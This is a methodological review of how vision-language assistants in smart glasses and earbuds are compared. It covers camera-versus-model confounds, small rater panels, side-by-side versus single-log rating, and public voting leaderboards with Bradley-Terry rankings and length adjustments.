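
Reading text improved most. Qwen2.5-VL and Moondream both read everything correctly at the higher resolution, gains of 170% and 84% respectively. Those gains imply that Qwen2.5-VL had read about 37% correctly at the lower resolution and Moondream about 54%. Moondream's clear lead at the lower resolution therefore disappeared at the higher one, though with only 20 scenes, a few answers could account for that lead. The team also doesn't report whether the people checking the answers knew which model or resolution each came from. But a gain this large in reading is plausible, because the model has to guess when the letters in a picture run together.

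### Pictures from smart glasses

*WearVQA* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures closer to what assistants in glasses receive. A team at Meta had people photograph daily life through Ray-Ban Meta glasses and write questions with short, definite answers. The set has 2,520 items, and 54% of the pictures have at least one of six flaws. GPT-4o graded the models' answers and agreed with human checkers 96% of the time.

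The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four strongest models in the detailed results. "Unzoomed" means that the subject is too small in the picture. (The paper's own table by flaw has a caption calling the figures errors, but they match its accuracies.)

| Pictures | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 58.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 45.9 |
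| Low light | 58.5 | 49.5 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Cut off | 50.2 | 43.0 | 44.2 | 46.0 |
| Blurred | 46.3 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| Rotated | 43.1 | 43.4 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| Occluded | 41.8 | 35.2 | 34.1 | 36.6 |
| Unzoomed | 30.9 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 29.6 |

The worst flaw by far was a subject too small in the frame, which wide-angle lenses produce. GPT-4o led by 7 points on good pictures but came third on unzoomed ones, although a 4-point gap on a few hundred pictures could be due to chance. All four models are now old and newer ones would no doubt score higher, but their accuracies still show which flaws to look for when comparing devices.

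These accuracies also depend on how the answers were worded. Chang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it began with something like "The image shows", because an assistant in glasses should talk about the scene rather than a picture. In the VueBuds study, the earbuds' answer about the can of sparkling water was correct, but it opened with those words and would have been marked wrong under this rule. Chang and colleagues also removed every question that all the main models answered correctly. Good pictures were probably more common among the removed questions, so the real gap in accuracy between good and bad pictures may be wider than the table shows.

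In a separate test, the team gave the models 413 of the pictures at two sizes, 960 by 1,280 pixels and 1,536 by 2,048. The larger size raised Gemini's accuracy by 7.5 points and Llama's by 3.9, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's and GPT-4o's by about 2 points each. This doesn't necessarily contradict the VueBuds result, because even the smaller pictures here have about 16 times as many pixels as the earbuds' larger ones. Extra pixels probably help most around the point where print becomes legible. Similarly, *GLIMPSE* (2026), which describes a text-reading system for wearables, reports that recognising text and reasoning about a scene need different resolutions.

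Poor light made surprisingly little difference. Chang and colleagues suggest that the subject of a dark picture may stand out because the clutter around it disappears. In *SNAP*, a more controlled experiment, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) also found models fairly tolerant of darkness. They photographed 100 arrangements of everyday objects with one camera on a tripod, varying the exposure from almost black to almost white, then asked 13 vision-language models and 43 people to name or count the objects. People did better than the models on well-exposed pictures and better than nearly all of them on over-exposed ones. On very dark pictures, people resorted to guessing and the models did better.

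People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so a rater with time to look would do better. But raters still can't reliably tell from a bad picture how much it handicapped a model, so telling them to "make allowance for the camera" would be a poor control. Most models also gave longer answers when a picture was too dark or too bright, while the Qwen models gave shorter ones. A camera can therefore affect ratings through answer length as well as accuracy.

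### Four ways to set up the comparison

A study can vary which picture each model receives and which picture raters see. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Models receive | Raters see | Possible sources of a gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own images | Their own device's picture | The same pictures | Camera, model and look of the picture |
| Reference photograph | Their own device's picture | One separate photograph | Camera and model together |
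| Identical file | The same picture | That picture | Model |
| Crossed | A picture from every camera | One separate photograph | Camera and model, measured separately |

Showing raters each device's own image makes sense only when the user also sees that image, as in an app that displays it beside the answer. With earbuds and most glasses, the user hears the answer while looking at the real object, so a reference photograph is closer to what the user sees.

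Public voting sites give every model the same image file, which removes the camera confound completely. However, the result applies only to the kind of picture used. Llama and Molmo would tie on crisp product photographs and get different ratings on flawed ones, so a company choosing a model for its glasses should test with photos taken by those glasses. The test set should include bad shots and good ones in roughly the proportion that wearers produce them.

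### Crossing cameras with models

Suppose an experimenter crosses a glasses camera and an earbud camera with two models, A and B, so that each model answers from both cameras' pictures. Raters score all the answers from 1 to 5 against a reference photograph, and the invented averages are:

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses camera | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Earbud camera | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
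| Average | 3.6 | 3.7 | |

The camera effect is the difference between the row averages, and the model effect is the difference between the column averages. The interaction is how much more one model gains from the better camera than the other does.

Camera effect (glasses over earbuds) = 4.2 − 3.1 = 1.1

Model effect (A over B) = 3.6 − 3.7 = −0.1

Interaction = (4.4 − 2.8) − (4.0 − 3.4) = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0

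Which model a company picks matters a good deal, and the better choice depends on the camera. A leads by 0.4 with the glasses camera, and B leads by 0.6 with the earbud camera. These leads nearly cancel when averaged, so the overall model effect is small. When an interaction is this large, the four separate scores are more useful than either average.

If the products on sale are glasses with model A and earbuds with model B, the glasses win by a full point, 4.4 to 3.4. The camera's share of that point depends on whether the camera or the model is changed first. Putting the glasses camera in the earbuds would raise their score from 3.4 to 4.0, and switching to model A would then raise it to 4.4, so the camera contributes 0.6 and the model 0.4. Switching the earbuds to model A first would lower their score from 3.4 to 2.8, and changing the camera would then raise it to 4.4, so the camera contributes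 1.6 and the model −0.6. Both calculations are correct because the camera and the model interact, so a device maker should instead ask which change it can actually make.

The crossed design takes more work because raters score four answers for each scene. They could see two at a time, with the experimenter balancing the pairs and their order across raters. The interaction is also harder to measure than the other two effects. If all four averages are equally uncertain, its margin of error is twice as large, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many scenes. With 20 scenes, an experimenter may find a clear camera effect but be unable to tell whether bad pictures lower one model's ratings more than the other's.

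Both cameras should photograph the scene from the same place at nearly the same moment, so that changes in the scene, such as a dog walking past, aren't mistaken for differences between cameras. Models can also give different answers to the same picture. Running each model several times per picture would show how much of the difference in answers between cameras comes from that variation.

### Studies that come close

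No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given one model matched pictures from smart glasses and a phone. The resolution test in the VueBuds study crossed five models with two picture sizes, but both sizes came from the same type of camera. The exposure experiment by Kotseruba and Tsotsos also had a crossed design but used a single camera, and they note that they could not test sensor type.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,422 pictures for *SUPERGLASSES* using three brands of glasses: 257 from Ray-Ban Meta, 797 from Xiaomi and 1,368 from RayNeo. Each picture has its own question, so a lower score on one brand's pictures could mean its questions were harder. The leaderboard is easy to misread because it groups some models under the names of the glasses, with Llama under Ray-Ban Meta and Qwen under RayNeo. But the overall scores cover the whole collection, so they compare models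 on identical files and don't measure differences between the three cameras.

DXOMARK, a company that tests cameras, has used the same scene to test several devices. For *AI-Powered SmartGlasses*, it asked six pairs of glasses to read the same page in bright, indoor and dim light. Each pair used its own camera and one AI assistant chosen for it, so the test compares whole devices. DXOMARK's *Smart Glasses Camera Benchmark* compares pictures from glasses with ones from an iPhone 13's front camera, but it rates the pictures rather than any answers about them. Asking a single model questions about such pictures would come close to the missing experiment, which would measure how much the camera alone changes the answer.

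*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a matched-camera comparison, with 730 pairs of photographs that show the same scene from the same angle, one taken with a modern phone and the other with an older digital camera. The paper studies image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for a model to work with. In a larger collection of photographs from the web, those numbers carried traces of the camera. For one widely used encoder, 70% of a photograph's ten closest matches came from the same broad type of camera (phone or non-phone), compared with 53% for the least affected encoder listed. A camera may therefore influence a model even when its pictures look fine to people. The encoder tests don't show whether this changes the answers an assistant gives.

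In a master's thesis from Delft, Vanhuynegem (2026) shows how to do the pairing in software. He applied 12 kinds of processing to pictures before sending them to four model configurations, and compared each processed picture with its original. This removes differences in difficulty between pictures, as matched photographs would. An experimenter could shrink phone photographs and strip their colour in the same way to imitate the earbuds. This would be an easy first test, though it wouldn't reproduce the angle, glare and movement of a camera on somebody's head.

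### When a reference photograph is unfair

A reference photograph also comes from a camera, and it may show colour that the earbuds never recorded or a different part of the scene. It may also show finer detail, since DXOMARK's *smartglasses camera testing* finds a substantial gap between glasses and the best current phones.

In a comparison of devices, it is usually fair to penalise an answer for missing colour or print, because the photograph represents what the wearer could see. The photographer should therefore stand where the wearer stood and not lean in for a close-up of the label, because omitting a detail is less of a failure if the wearer could not have seen it.

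Differences in framing are harder to judge. It is fair to penalize the glasses if they cut off half the label because wearers can't see what they are photographing, but not if the experimenter aimed badly once. Having several people photograph each scene would distinguish a recurring problem from an accident. The phone's picture can also miss something. The earbuds' two cameras together cover up to 108 degrees, so their model may correctly mention a cup outside the phone's picture, and a rater would probably think the model had invented it.

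The phone's colours may also be inaccurate. For questions with a definite answer, it is safer to give raters the verified fact along with the photograph, much as Garg and colleagues gave their checkers the name of each product.

A response that the image is unreadable should be scored differently when comparing devices than when comparing models. Suppose the print on a granola bar is illegible in the device's picture, and the model responds that it can't read the label. In a comparison of devices, that response should score below a correct answer but above a confident, made-up one. In a comparison of models given the same image file, it may be the best possible response, but raters looking at a sharp photograph of the bar might prefer a guess.

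When a closed device makes a crossed design impossible, its saved pictures can still help explain a low score. Two people who haven't seen the answers could record whether each picture contains the information needed. If it does and the answer is wrong, the error more likely came from the model than the camera. For example, looking for a seventh paintbrush in the earbuds' picture would help show whether the camera or Qwen2.5-VL caused the miscount. This check is less reliable for very dark or very bright pictures, where people and models miss different things.

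## Rating recorded sessions from many devices: the Egocentric Co-Pilot study

Ten devices are too many to compare side by side on a questionnaire, as the VueBuds study did with two. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a larger group by recording every device in use and showing raters the recordings one at a time. The paper's own system, also called Egocentric Co-Pilot, is software for smart glasses in which a language model sends each spoken request to a suitable tool, such as a nutrition database or a chess engine. The study compared it with commercial devices and a human assistant.

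For each task, the researchers gave every system the same request and logged what happened. Four people who had used AI assistants before rated the logs in random order, without seeing the systems' names. They gave each log two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well the assistant understood the request and one for how successfully it carried out the task. A system's overall score is the average of the two. In the paper's text, the human scored 4.92, Co-Pilot 4.70 and every commercial device lower. In the chart, the top two scores are 4.90 and 4.68, but the gap is 0.22 in both.

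Averaging the two scores loses some information. An assistant that understands a request perfectly but then explains that it can't help might get a 5 and a 1, which average to 3, the same as an assistant that half understood and half succeeded. The paper also doesn't give the number of tasks the raters judged.

### What a recording holds constant

Yang and colleagues chose recordings because live sessions "would confound AI quality with hardware, network, and connectivity differences". Recordings remove some of these differences because everyone who rates a log judges the same performance, whereas in live use the connection may be better for one person than for another. Recordings also make blinding possible, since a person wearing Ray-Bans would know which device they were using.

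Recorded sessions don't remove the differences between devices, because each saved answer already depended on its device's microphone, camera and connection. The Even G1, one of the devices compared, has no camera or speakers, as Stuff's *These smart AR glasses may have finally got things right* explains. On a task that requires seeing something, its log would reflect a hardware limit. Co-Pilot's own failures also suggest that input quality affects the answers. In a sample that Yang and colleagues inspected, the most common failures were misperceived scenes and misunderstood requests, especially in poor light or when the wearer's head moved quickly. Co-Pilot also needs a stable connection, and its glasses last about 20 minutes when streaming continuously and slow down as the battery drains.

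Rating recorded sessions can make chance failures affect the scores more than they would in live testing. Suppose a device loses its connection in one session out of ten, and each loss turns a 5 into a 1. If the researchers record each of 20 tasks once, chance will typically shift the device's average by about 0.27. Showing the logs to a hundred raters instead of four wouldn't reduce that error, because they would all see the same failures. If four people each tried the 20 tasks live, the typical error would be about 0.13. Recording every task several times would reduce the error in a similar way.

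One comparison in the study holds most of the hardware constant. According to the chart, Co-Pilot ran on the RayNeo X2, and the commercial devices included the X2 with its standard assistant. (In the appendix, the Co-Pilot device is the X2 Pro, so the two may not have been identical.) A gap between these two systems probably comes from software, which is what the researchers wanted to measure, so it would have been a better main result than Co-Pilot's lead over all the commercial devices.

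Rating recordings is a well-established way to compare whole devices. The International Telecommunication Union's standard *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) covers tests in which people judge audio and video without interacting. It explicitly includes tests where the effects of the device and the material are confounded.

Raters can't judge from a log how an assistant feels to use. The study's main text describes the logs as audio, video and transcripts, but the appendix lists transcripts, key video frames and short summaries of what the system did. Raters given only the materials listed in the appendix would not see a long wait for an answer. They could also only guess at the user's frustration, which *VisionClaw* (2026) measured by having 12 people use three versions of a smart-glasses assistant and rate their own frustration from 0 to 20.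 The average was 5.2 for the version without an agent to carry out tasks and 2.6 for the full version.

### What the example logs give away

The paper prints logs for two requests, "What's the weather like today?" and "Book me a restaurant nearby." The table summarizes these logs, using "right" and "wrong" for the paper's ticks and crosses, most of which concern the location.

| System | Weather | Restaurant |
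|---|---|---|
| RayNeo X3 Pro | Finds no forecast | Can't book yet; feature planned |
| RayNeo V3 | Finds no forecast | Can't book; invites the user to name a city |
| RayNeo X2 | Heavy rain in Beijing (wrong) | Advertisement for a delivery service (wrong) |
| SHARGE A1 | Beijing and "Lauderdale" (both wrong) | Asks for location and preferences |
| Xiaomi | 15 to 25°C (right) | Can't book; suggests apps, including Meituan |
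| Even G1 | 28°C and clear (right) | Lists five places nearby (right) |
| Ray-Ban Meta | 23°C and sunny (right) | Can't book; offers recommendations |
| Rabbit r1 | 34°C in North Carolina (wrong) | Narrates a web search, then lists places in London |
| Apple Vision Pro | 20°C and cloudy (right) | Explains how to book, with web citations |
| Egocentric Co-Pilot | Asks for location | Asks for location |
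| Human | Asks for location | Asks for location |

The table has eleven rows, but the appendix mentions nine systems, supposedly including Co-Pilot and the human. Perhaps "nine" counts only the commercial devices, which would bring the total to eleven. It's also possible that two devices appear in the example and not in the scores.

Neither request needs a camera. Other tasks did, such as advice on a board game in progress, but the overall scores combine all the tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well any of these systems answers questions about images. The scores also depend on the mix of tasks. Co-Pilot uses a chess engine for its board-game advice, and the paper opens with an illustration of general-purpose models giving evasive answers to such a question, so every extra board-game task would probably widen Co-Pilot's lead. That lead would be relevant to a buyer who plays chess, but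 the team that gave Co-Pilot the engine also picked the tasks.

Removing the names still leaves many clues to which system gave an answer. An answer with an advertisement in it, or a promise that the feature is coming, obviously comes from a commercial product. The Rabbit r1's log includes accepting cookies and completing a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It also contains a garbled phone number and the question "Is taste suitable for a gift?", which look like transcription errors. Putting all the answers into one format would hide the layout of the citations, but not the advertisement. The summaries of each system's actions could also reveal its identity, because whoever wrote them may have known which system they were describing.

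In the printed logs, the label "Anonymized Location" replaces most of the correct places, while Beijing and Brunswick County remain visible. If raters saw the logs like this, they could tell from the masking which forecasts were right, even without the ticks and crosses. The researchers may have added the masks and marks only for publication, just as they must have added the device names.

The forecasts also cast doubt on the "identical prompts and environments" that Yang and colleagues describe. Three devices credited with the right location reported current temperatures of 20, 23 and 28°C, so the researchers probably recorded them at different times or in different places. This is harmless for a weather question, but the light could also differ between recordings of a camera task.

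Only Co-Pilot and the human asked for a location both times, and both asked briefly. Co-Pilot's weather answer has 10 words, compared with about 100 for the RayNeo X2's. A rater could easily have taken Co-Pilot and the human for the same assistant, or taken both for people. Hiding the human among the machines was sensible, because labels affect scores. The ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) reports that the word "reference" sways about 30% of viewers in video quality tests. They give the labelled original full marks but score the same clip quite differently when it is unlabelled. But if raters guess from the style that an answer is human and favour it, Co-Pilot may benefit too.

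It isn't clear how to score an assistant that asks for the user's location. The request may merit a 5 for understanding, but it does little to complete the task, since the user still doesn't know whether to take an umbrella, and four devices gave the local weather straight away. The printed log ends at the question. If the real log continued, the example is misleading, and if it didn't, a high score for execution would be hard to justify. The study's other measure, the share of tasks completed "without human intervention", is also hard to apply here, because telling the assistant where you are could reasonably count as an intervention. Access to the user's location also depends on the device and its settings, which the recordings were supposed to keep out of the comparison.

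### What four raters can support

The ITU standard for television pictures calls for at least 15 observers and for labelling any smaller study "informal". *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)* (Pérez, Janowski and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates of the uncertainty in a single clip's average score on a five-point scale. The confidence interval is about 0.5 with 24 raters, 0.7 with 15, 1.1 with 9 and 1.5 with 6. With the Co-Pilot study's four raters it would be wider still, so the scores for any single task in that study would be nearly useless.

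Averages over many tasks are steadier because a rater's random errors tend to cancel out, but any general tendency to score above or below the true quality remains. Pérez and colleagues cite a standard deviation of 0.34 points for this tendency, or 0.17 for the average of four raters. Four different raters might therefore have given Co-Pilot 4.5 instead of 4.7. They would have moved the other systems' scores too, so the gaps between systems are more reliable than the scores themselves.

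Differences in taste are harder to deal with. Some people like an assistant that checks before acting, and others find the checking tiresome. If people in general were evenly split between two systems, four raters would still all prefer the same one one time in eight. The gap of 0.22 between Co-Pilot and the human is especially fragile. If the four raters' individual gaps were 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.43, all favouring the human, they would average 0.22, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.50. Yang and colleagues call Co-Pilot's lead over the commercial devices significant without describing a statistical test. A large lead could well prove significant in a test, and publishing each rater's averages would let readers check.

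The scores are also close to the top of the scale, which makes the best systems look more alike. If every mark were a 5 or a 3, an average of 4.70 would mean that 15% of Co-Pilot's marks were 3s, and an average of 4.92 would mean that 4% of the human's were. Co-Pilot would then have nearly four times as many 3s as the human, though the paper describes it as "approaching the human baseline". For one of its methods, the ITU advises choosing material so that the overall average is near 3. Harder tasks would have brought the averages closer to that here.

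A small panel can do more if its members rate everything several times. Pérez and colleagues propose this for quick pre-tests by a company's own staff, and tested it by having 20 people each rate 110 short video clips ten times. Repetition averages out a rater's random errors but doesn't add the preferences of other people. It also works better for rating video quality than for rating an assistant's answers, because few people remember how blurred a clip was, but they easily remember an odd answer, such as an advertisement in reply to a restaurant request.

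### One log at a time, or two together

Showing raters one log at a time avoids the left-right position bias of a side-by-side form, but the order of the logs can still affect scores. The ITU warns that this effect is strong for clips shown singly and recommends a different random order for each observer. Yang and colleagues shuffled the logs but don't say whether each rater got a separate shuffle.

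The weather logs show how order could affect ratings. A rater who reads Co-Pilot's question first may think it a sensible start. A rater who has just read Ray-Ban Meta's local forecast knows that an assistant can answer without asking, and may mark the question down. After two failed searches, the same question may look good again. If raters read all eleven logs for a task in a row, each log could follow any of the ten others, and four raters could cover at most four of those ten possibilities. Mixing the tasks would separate the competing answers, but raters would then remember the other answers less clearly when comparing them.

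When two answers appear side by side, raters don't have to rely on memory, and each answer is always compared with the same rival. However, Zouhar and colleagues found that professional translators were less consistent when they scored texts in pairs. Pairing can still keep the rest of the session from affecting the comparison. The ITU describes an experiment in which four laboratories tested three rating methods. With two of them, viewers rated a picture lower when most of the others were good and higher when most were bad. This effect did not appear with the third method, in which viewers scored both pictures in a pair without knowing which was the original, and the experimenters used the difference between the two scores. Presumably the surrounding pictures shifted both scores alike.

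The drawback is that eleven systems make 55 pairs for every task, compared with 11 single logs. But Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to compare Co-Pilot with each of the others, which takes only ten pairs. For each pair, two raters could see Co-Pilot's log first and two could see it second. Comparing Co-Pilot only with the RayNeo X2's standard assistant would take one pair per task, which would leave time for many more tasks and keep the hardware nearly the same.

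## Public voting on users' own images: WildVision and VisionArena

Comparing every pair of 102 models would take 5,151 comparisons per task. Public voting sites can still rank that many models because each visitor compares only two, using their own picture and question, and the site combines the votes. Two research groups have described such votes on images in detail. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built their own site for *WildVision*. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, which began with text-only questions and is now called Arena.

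### How a vote works

A visitor uploads a picture and types a question about it. The site picks two vision-language models, sends each the picture and question, and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both bad". The site then shows which models wrote the answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter hasn't yet seen the names, and the site draws two new models after every vote.

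The voter is also the person who asked the question, unlike the raters in the VueBuds and Egocentric Co-Pilot studies. Someone who has photographed a menu knows what they want from it and can check the answers against it. But people often ask because they don't know the answer. One WildVision user uploaded building plans and asked whether they complied with the Ontario building code, and probably couldn't have told a correct answer from a confident mistake. Another uploaded a picture puzzle from *Mad* magazine, adding that they knew the solution and wanted to see whether the model could find it. That user could judge the answer reliably, but people rarely need an assistant's help with questions they can already answer.

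### One file for both models, but any kind of picture

Because both models answer from the same file, neither can lose a vote through having a worse camera.

Picture quality is still not controlled, so one vote may concern a sharp screenshot and the next a blurred photograph taken at night. Over thousands of votes, random pairing gives models tested in the same period roughly the same mix of pictures. But the mix affects the ranking if some models handle bad pictures better than others, as Llama did compared with Molmo in Garg and colleagues' study. Both research groups sort their votes by type of question but not by picture quality, so readers can't tell how much it affects the rankings.

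The mix of pictures and questions also differs from what smart glasses produce. Chou and colleagues found that most questions involved reading text and many pictures showed homework or diagrams. They list visual assistance among the uses that their data underrepresents.

### Left and right votes in WildVision

Lu and colleagues collected 8,076 votes over 102 days. Voters chose the left answer 2,932 times and the right answer 2,839 times, declared 979 ties and rejected both answers 1,326 times. The left answer won 50.8% of the 5,771 decided votes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49.5% to 52.1%, so this result is consistent with an even split.

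The even split does rule out a large overall bias towards one side. Suppose the site places models on the left or right at random, a fraction *f* of voters always choose the left answer, and the rest judge the answers on their merits. The left answer then wins

*f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 1/2 + *f*/2

of the decided votes. A share of 50.8% gives an *f* of 1.6%, and the top of the confidence interval gives about 4%.

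Balanced totals, however, are weak evidence about individual votes. If 15% of voters always clicked left and another 15% always clicked right, the totals would be even, but about 30% of the votes would not depend on the answers. People clicking at random would also produce an even split. A bias that affects only close calls could be hard to detect among many easy decisions. Since each item normally has a single voter, there is no way to tell whether that person would have voted differently if the answers had been swapped.

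The totals also include 1,440 votes, or 18%, that were not anonymous. Lu and colleagues don't mention leaving these out of their ranking. The numbers of comparisons they list for their 22 models imply a total of 8,889, far more than the 6,636 anonymous votes, so the ranking probably includes votes from people who could see the models' names.

### Do voters agree with experts?

*VisionArena* contains 30,000 comparisons of 17 models by 14,031 people, or about two per person. Chou and colleagues had doctoral students judge some of the comparisons again. On 100 of them, users and these experts agreed 72% of the time, excluding ties, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 56% and 59%. Lu and colleagues ran a similar check on 100 votes and found 72.5% agreement between users and two experts.

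Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 72% is less impressive than it sounds. A simple calculation gives a better idea of what it means. Suppose every pair has one better answer and each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77

This gives a *q* of about 0.87. To agree with such experts 72% of the time, users must pick the better answer about 80% of the time. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and with only 100 of them, the difference between users and experts could be due to chance. Still, ordinary voters don't seem to be much worse judges than doctoral students.

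However, the experts voted for the answers they preferred, so agreement could reflect shared tastes rather than correct judgement. If both groups like long answers, they will agree more often for that reason alone. Chou and colleagues stress that their ranking measures preferences and does not explicitly test factual accuracy.

Individual mistakes do less harm to a ranking than to a single result. The researchers also calculated model scores from a larger set of 516 expert judgements, and these correlated at 0.88 with the scores from users' votes. Random mistakes mostly make models look closer together. If a fifth of voters clicked at random, a model that careful voters preferred 70% of the time would win 66% of its votes, so it would still rank higher, but by a smaller margin. A shared preference for long answers is a bigger problem because collecting more votes doesn't cancel it.

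### From votes to a ranking

Both groups turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. One way to derive it is to imagine that a voter silently scores both answers and votes for the one with the higher score. The item and rater effects are the same for both answers, so they cancel. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of models A and B. Leaving position aside, the voter chooses A when

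*a* + noise in A's score > *b* + noise in B's score

or, put another way, when the noise favours B by less than *a* − *b*. If the difference in noise follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like the familiar bell curve, the probability *P* that A wins is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Rearranging this gives

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* − *b*

The difference in strength is therefore the logarithm of A's odds of winning. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes as likely as possible.

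If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, A's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the difference in strength is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Voting sites usually multiply strengths by about 174 to put them on the scale of chess ratings, where A leads by 70 points. If B also beats C in 60 of 100 votes, the rating model predicts that A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should win 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. A site can therefore rank 102 models without collecting many votes on all 5,151 pairs.

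Predictions based on ratings can fail because one number has to describe how a model fares against every opponent. In WildVision's ranking, GPT-4o scored 1235 and GPT-4V scored 1132, which implies that GPT-4o should win 64% of their comparisons, but it won 77%. There may have been too few direct comparisons for the difference to mean much, and the treatment of ties could explain some of it. GPT-4o may also have been especially good at the questions where GPT-4V failed.

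The Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties, so Lu and colleagues count half of them as wins for the left answer and half as wins for the right, which pulls the two models' scores closer together. Bradley–Terry also does not account for votes that reject both answers. In *VisionArena*, people cast such votes in 31% of homework comparisons and 11% of comparisons asking for a description of the picture, so the top-ranked model for homework may still often get it wrong.

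### Adjusting for length and layout

Chou and colleagues extended the model to estimate how much the style of an answer affects votes. With one style feature, such as length, the equation becomes

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* − *b* + *gz*

where *z* is a normalised difference in length between A's answer and B's, and *g* is the effect of that difference on votes. The computer estimates *g* together with the strengths. A positive value means that voters tend to prefer the longer answer, even after allowing for which models wrote the two answers. The researchers used similar terms for bold text, lists, headings and the number of named people, places and things.

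Length had by far the largest effect. The last column below shows how often the longer answer would win if the models were equally strong and *z* were 1.

| Type of question | Length coefficient | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the picture | 0.46 | 61% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 59% |
| Humour | 0.30 | 57% |
| All questions | 0.27 | 57% |
| Reading text | 0.25 | 56% |
| Diagrams | 0.20 | 55% |
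| Coding | 0.20 | 55% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 55% |
| Naming things | 0.17 | 54% |

Chou and colleagues don't say how large a difference in length gives a *z* of 1, so the contrast between types of question is more informative than the percentages. They suggest that most models describe pictures adequately, so people vote on style. Length matters less for homework questions, which usually have a right answer. When the question asked the model to name something, voters responded more to the number of specific names in an answer than to its length.

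Visitors also asked for descriptions, jokes and stories more often in anonymous comparisons than in chats with a single model, where homework and coding were more common. The overall ranking therefore gives extra weight to the questions on which answer length matters most.

The adjustment changed some models' rankings considerably. InternVL2 fell in most categories, while Claude 3 Haiku rose. On a separate set of 500 questions, InternVL2's answers averaged 515 tokens (word fragments), compared with 155 for Haiku's.

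Suppose again that A beats B 60% of the time, but A's answers are always longer by one unit of *z*. With a length coefficient of 0.27, the difference in strength falls from 0.41 to about 0.14, and A would win only 53% of comparisons between answers of equal length. Votes on A and B alone can't separate the effect of length from the difference in strength, because A's answer is always longer by the same amount. The coefficient has to be estimated from other comparisons, in which a model's answer is sometimes longer than its rival's and sometimes shorter. The estimate also relies on length having the same effect everywhere, which the table shows is not quite true.

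Even a good estimate of the effect of length can't show why voters preferred the longer answer. It may have looked more thorough, or it may have included a step that the shorter one left out. In the second case, the adjustment removes credit that the model deserved. The adjustment also doesn't account for features that nobody measured, such as a warm tone or unjustified confidence, and it can't correct votes for a persuasive mistake. Still, estimating the effect of length is more realistic than telling raters to ignore it, as the VueBuds form did. Publishing rankings with and without the adjustment would be sensible, since some users want longer answers.

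### The vision leaderboard in 2026

Image voting has grown quickly since Chatbot Arena introduced it. The site has published its results first as LMSYS, then as LMArena and then as Arena. LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024) reported 17,429 votes in the first two weeks. By October 2025, LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025) listed 532,681 votes on 79 models. By 13 March 2026, the list from Arena (2026) had 694,202 votes on 102 models.

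The highest score on that list was 1288, with a margin of 8 points either way. The next two models scored 1279 and 1278, so given Arena's margins, the leader could rank anywhere from first to fourth. A 9-point lead means voters would prefer the first model's answer to the second's about 51% of the time, a difference few users would notice. The leader would beat the last-place model, which scored 883, about 91% of the time. The margins vary from 6 points for a model with 81,858 votes to 21 for one with 809.

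The March ranking is out of date. Arena added Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to the vision leaderboard in September and Claude Opus 5.5 in October, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

The changelog also describes how Arena filters votes. Visitors can defeat the blinding by typing "What is your name?", so Arena discards conversations in which they try to identify a model, which make up less than 4% of votes. It also discards about 10% of votes as duplicates and removes people with statistically odd voting patterns. In September 2025, it removed requests for new pictures from the vision votes because the models there could only answer in text. These filters don't stop a regular user from recognising a model by its style.

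### The "Leaderboard Illusion" dispute

In 2025 Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of how Chatbot Arena treated different companies. They objected mainly to secret testing, in which a company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores, and publish only the best. The Decoder reports that Meta tested at least 27 versions between January and March 2025, compared with 10 for Google and 7 for Amazon. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts 43 for Meta when the vision leaderboard is included.

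Choosing the best score among many versions of a model exaggerates its quality, even if the versions are identical, because the highest score is probably inflated by chance. On the March 2026 vision list, models with about 3,000 votes have margins of error of about 12 points, or a standard error of about 6. The best of 27 identical versions would score about 12 points too high on average, or 2 standard errors. An increase of that size would have lifted the fourth model on the list to second place.

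LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It rejects a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, arguing that this number came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. The operators also point out that the error fades once new people vote on the released model, which is true of the part due to luck. If a score combines 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, about half the exaggeration remains, and after 27,000 new votes a tenth remains.

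LMArena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best model, that any company may do it, and that its policy had been public for over a year. LMSYS (2024) did publish rules for anonymous testing in March of that year. But a company that tests more versions still benefits more, because it has more chances to get a high score by luck and learns more about what voters like. Under the 2024 rules, companies testing unreleased models could receive samples of up to 20% of the votes.

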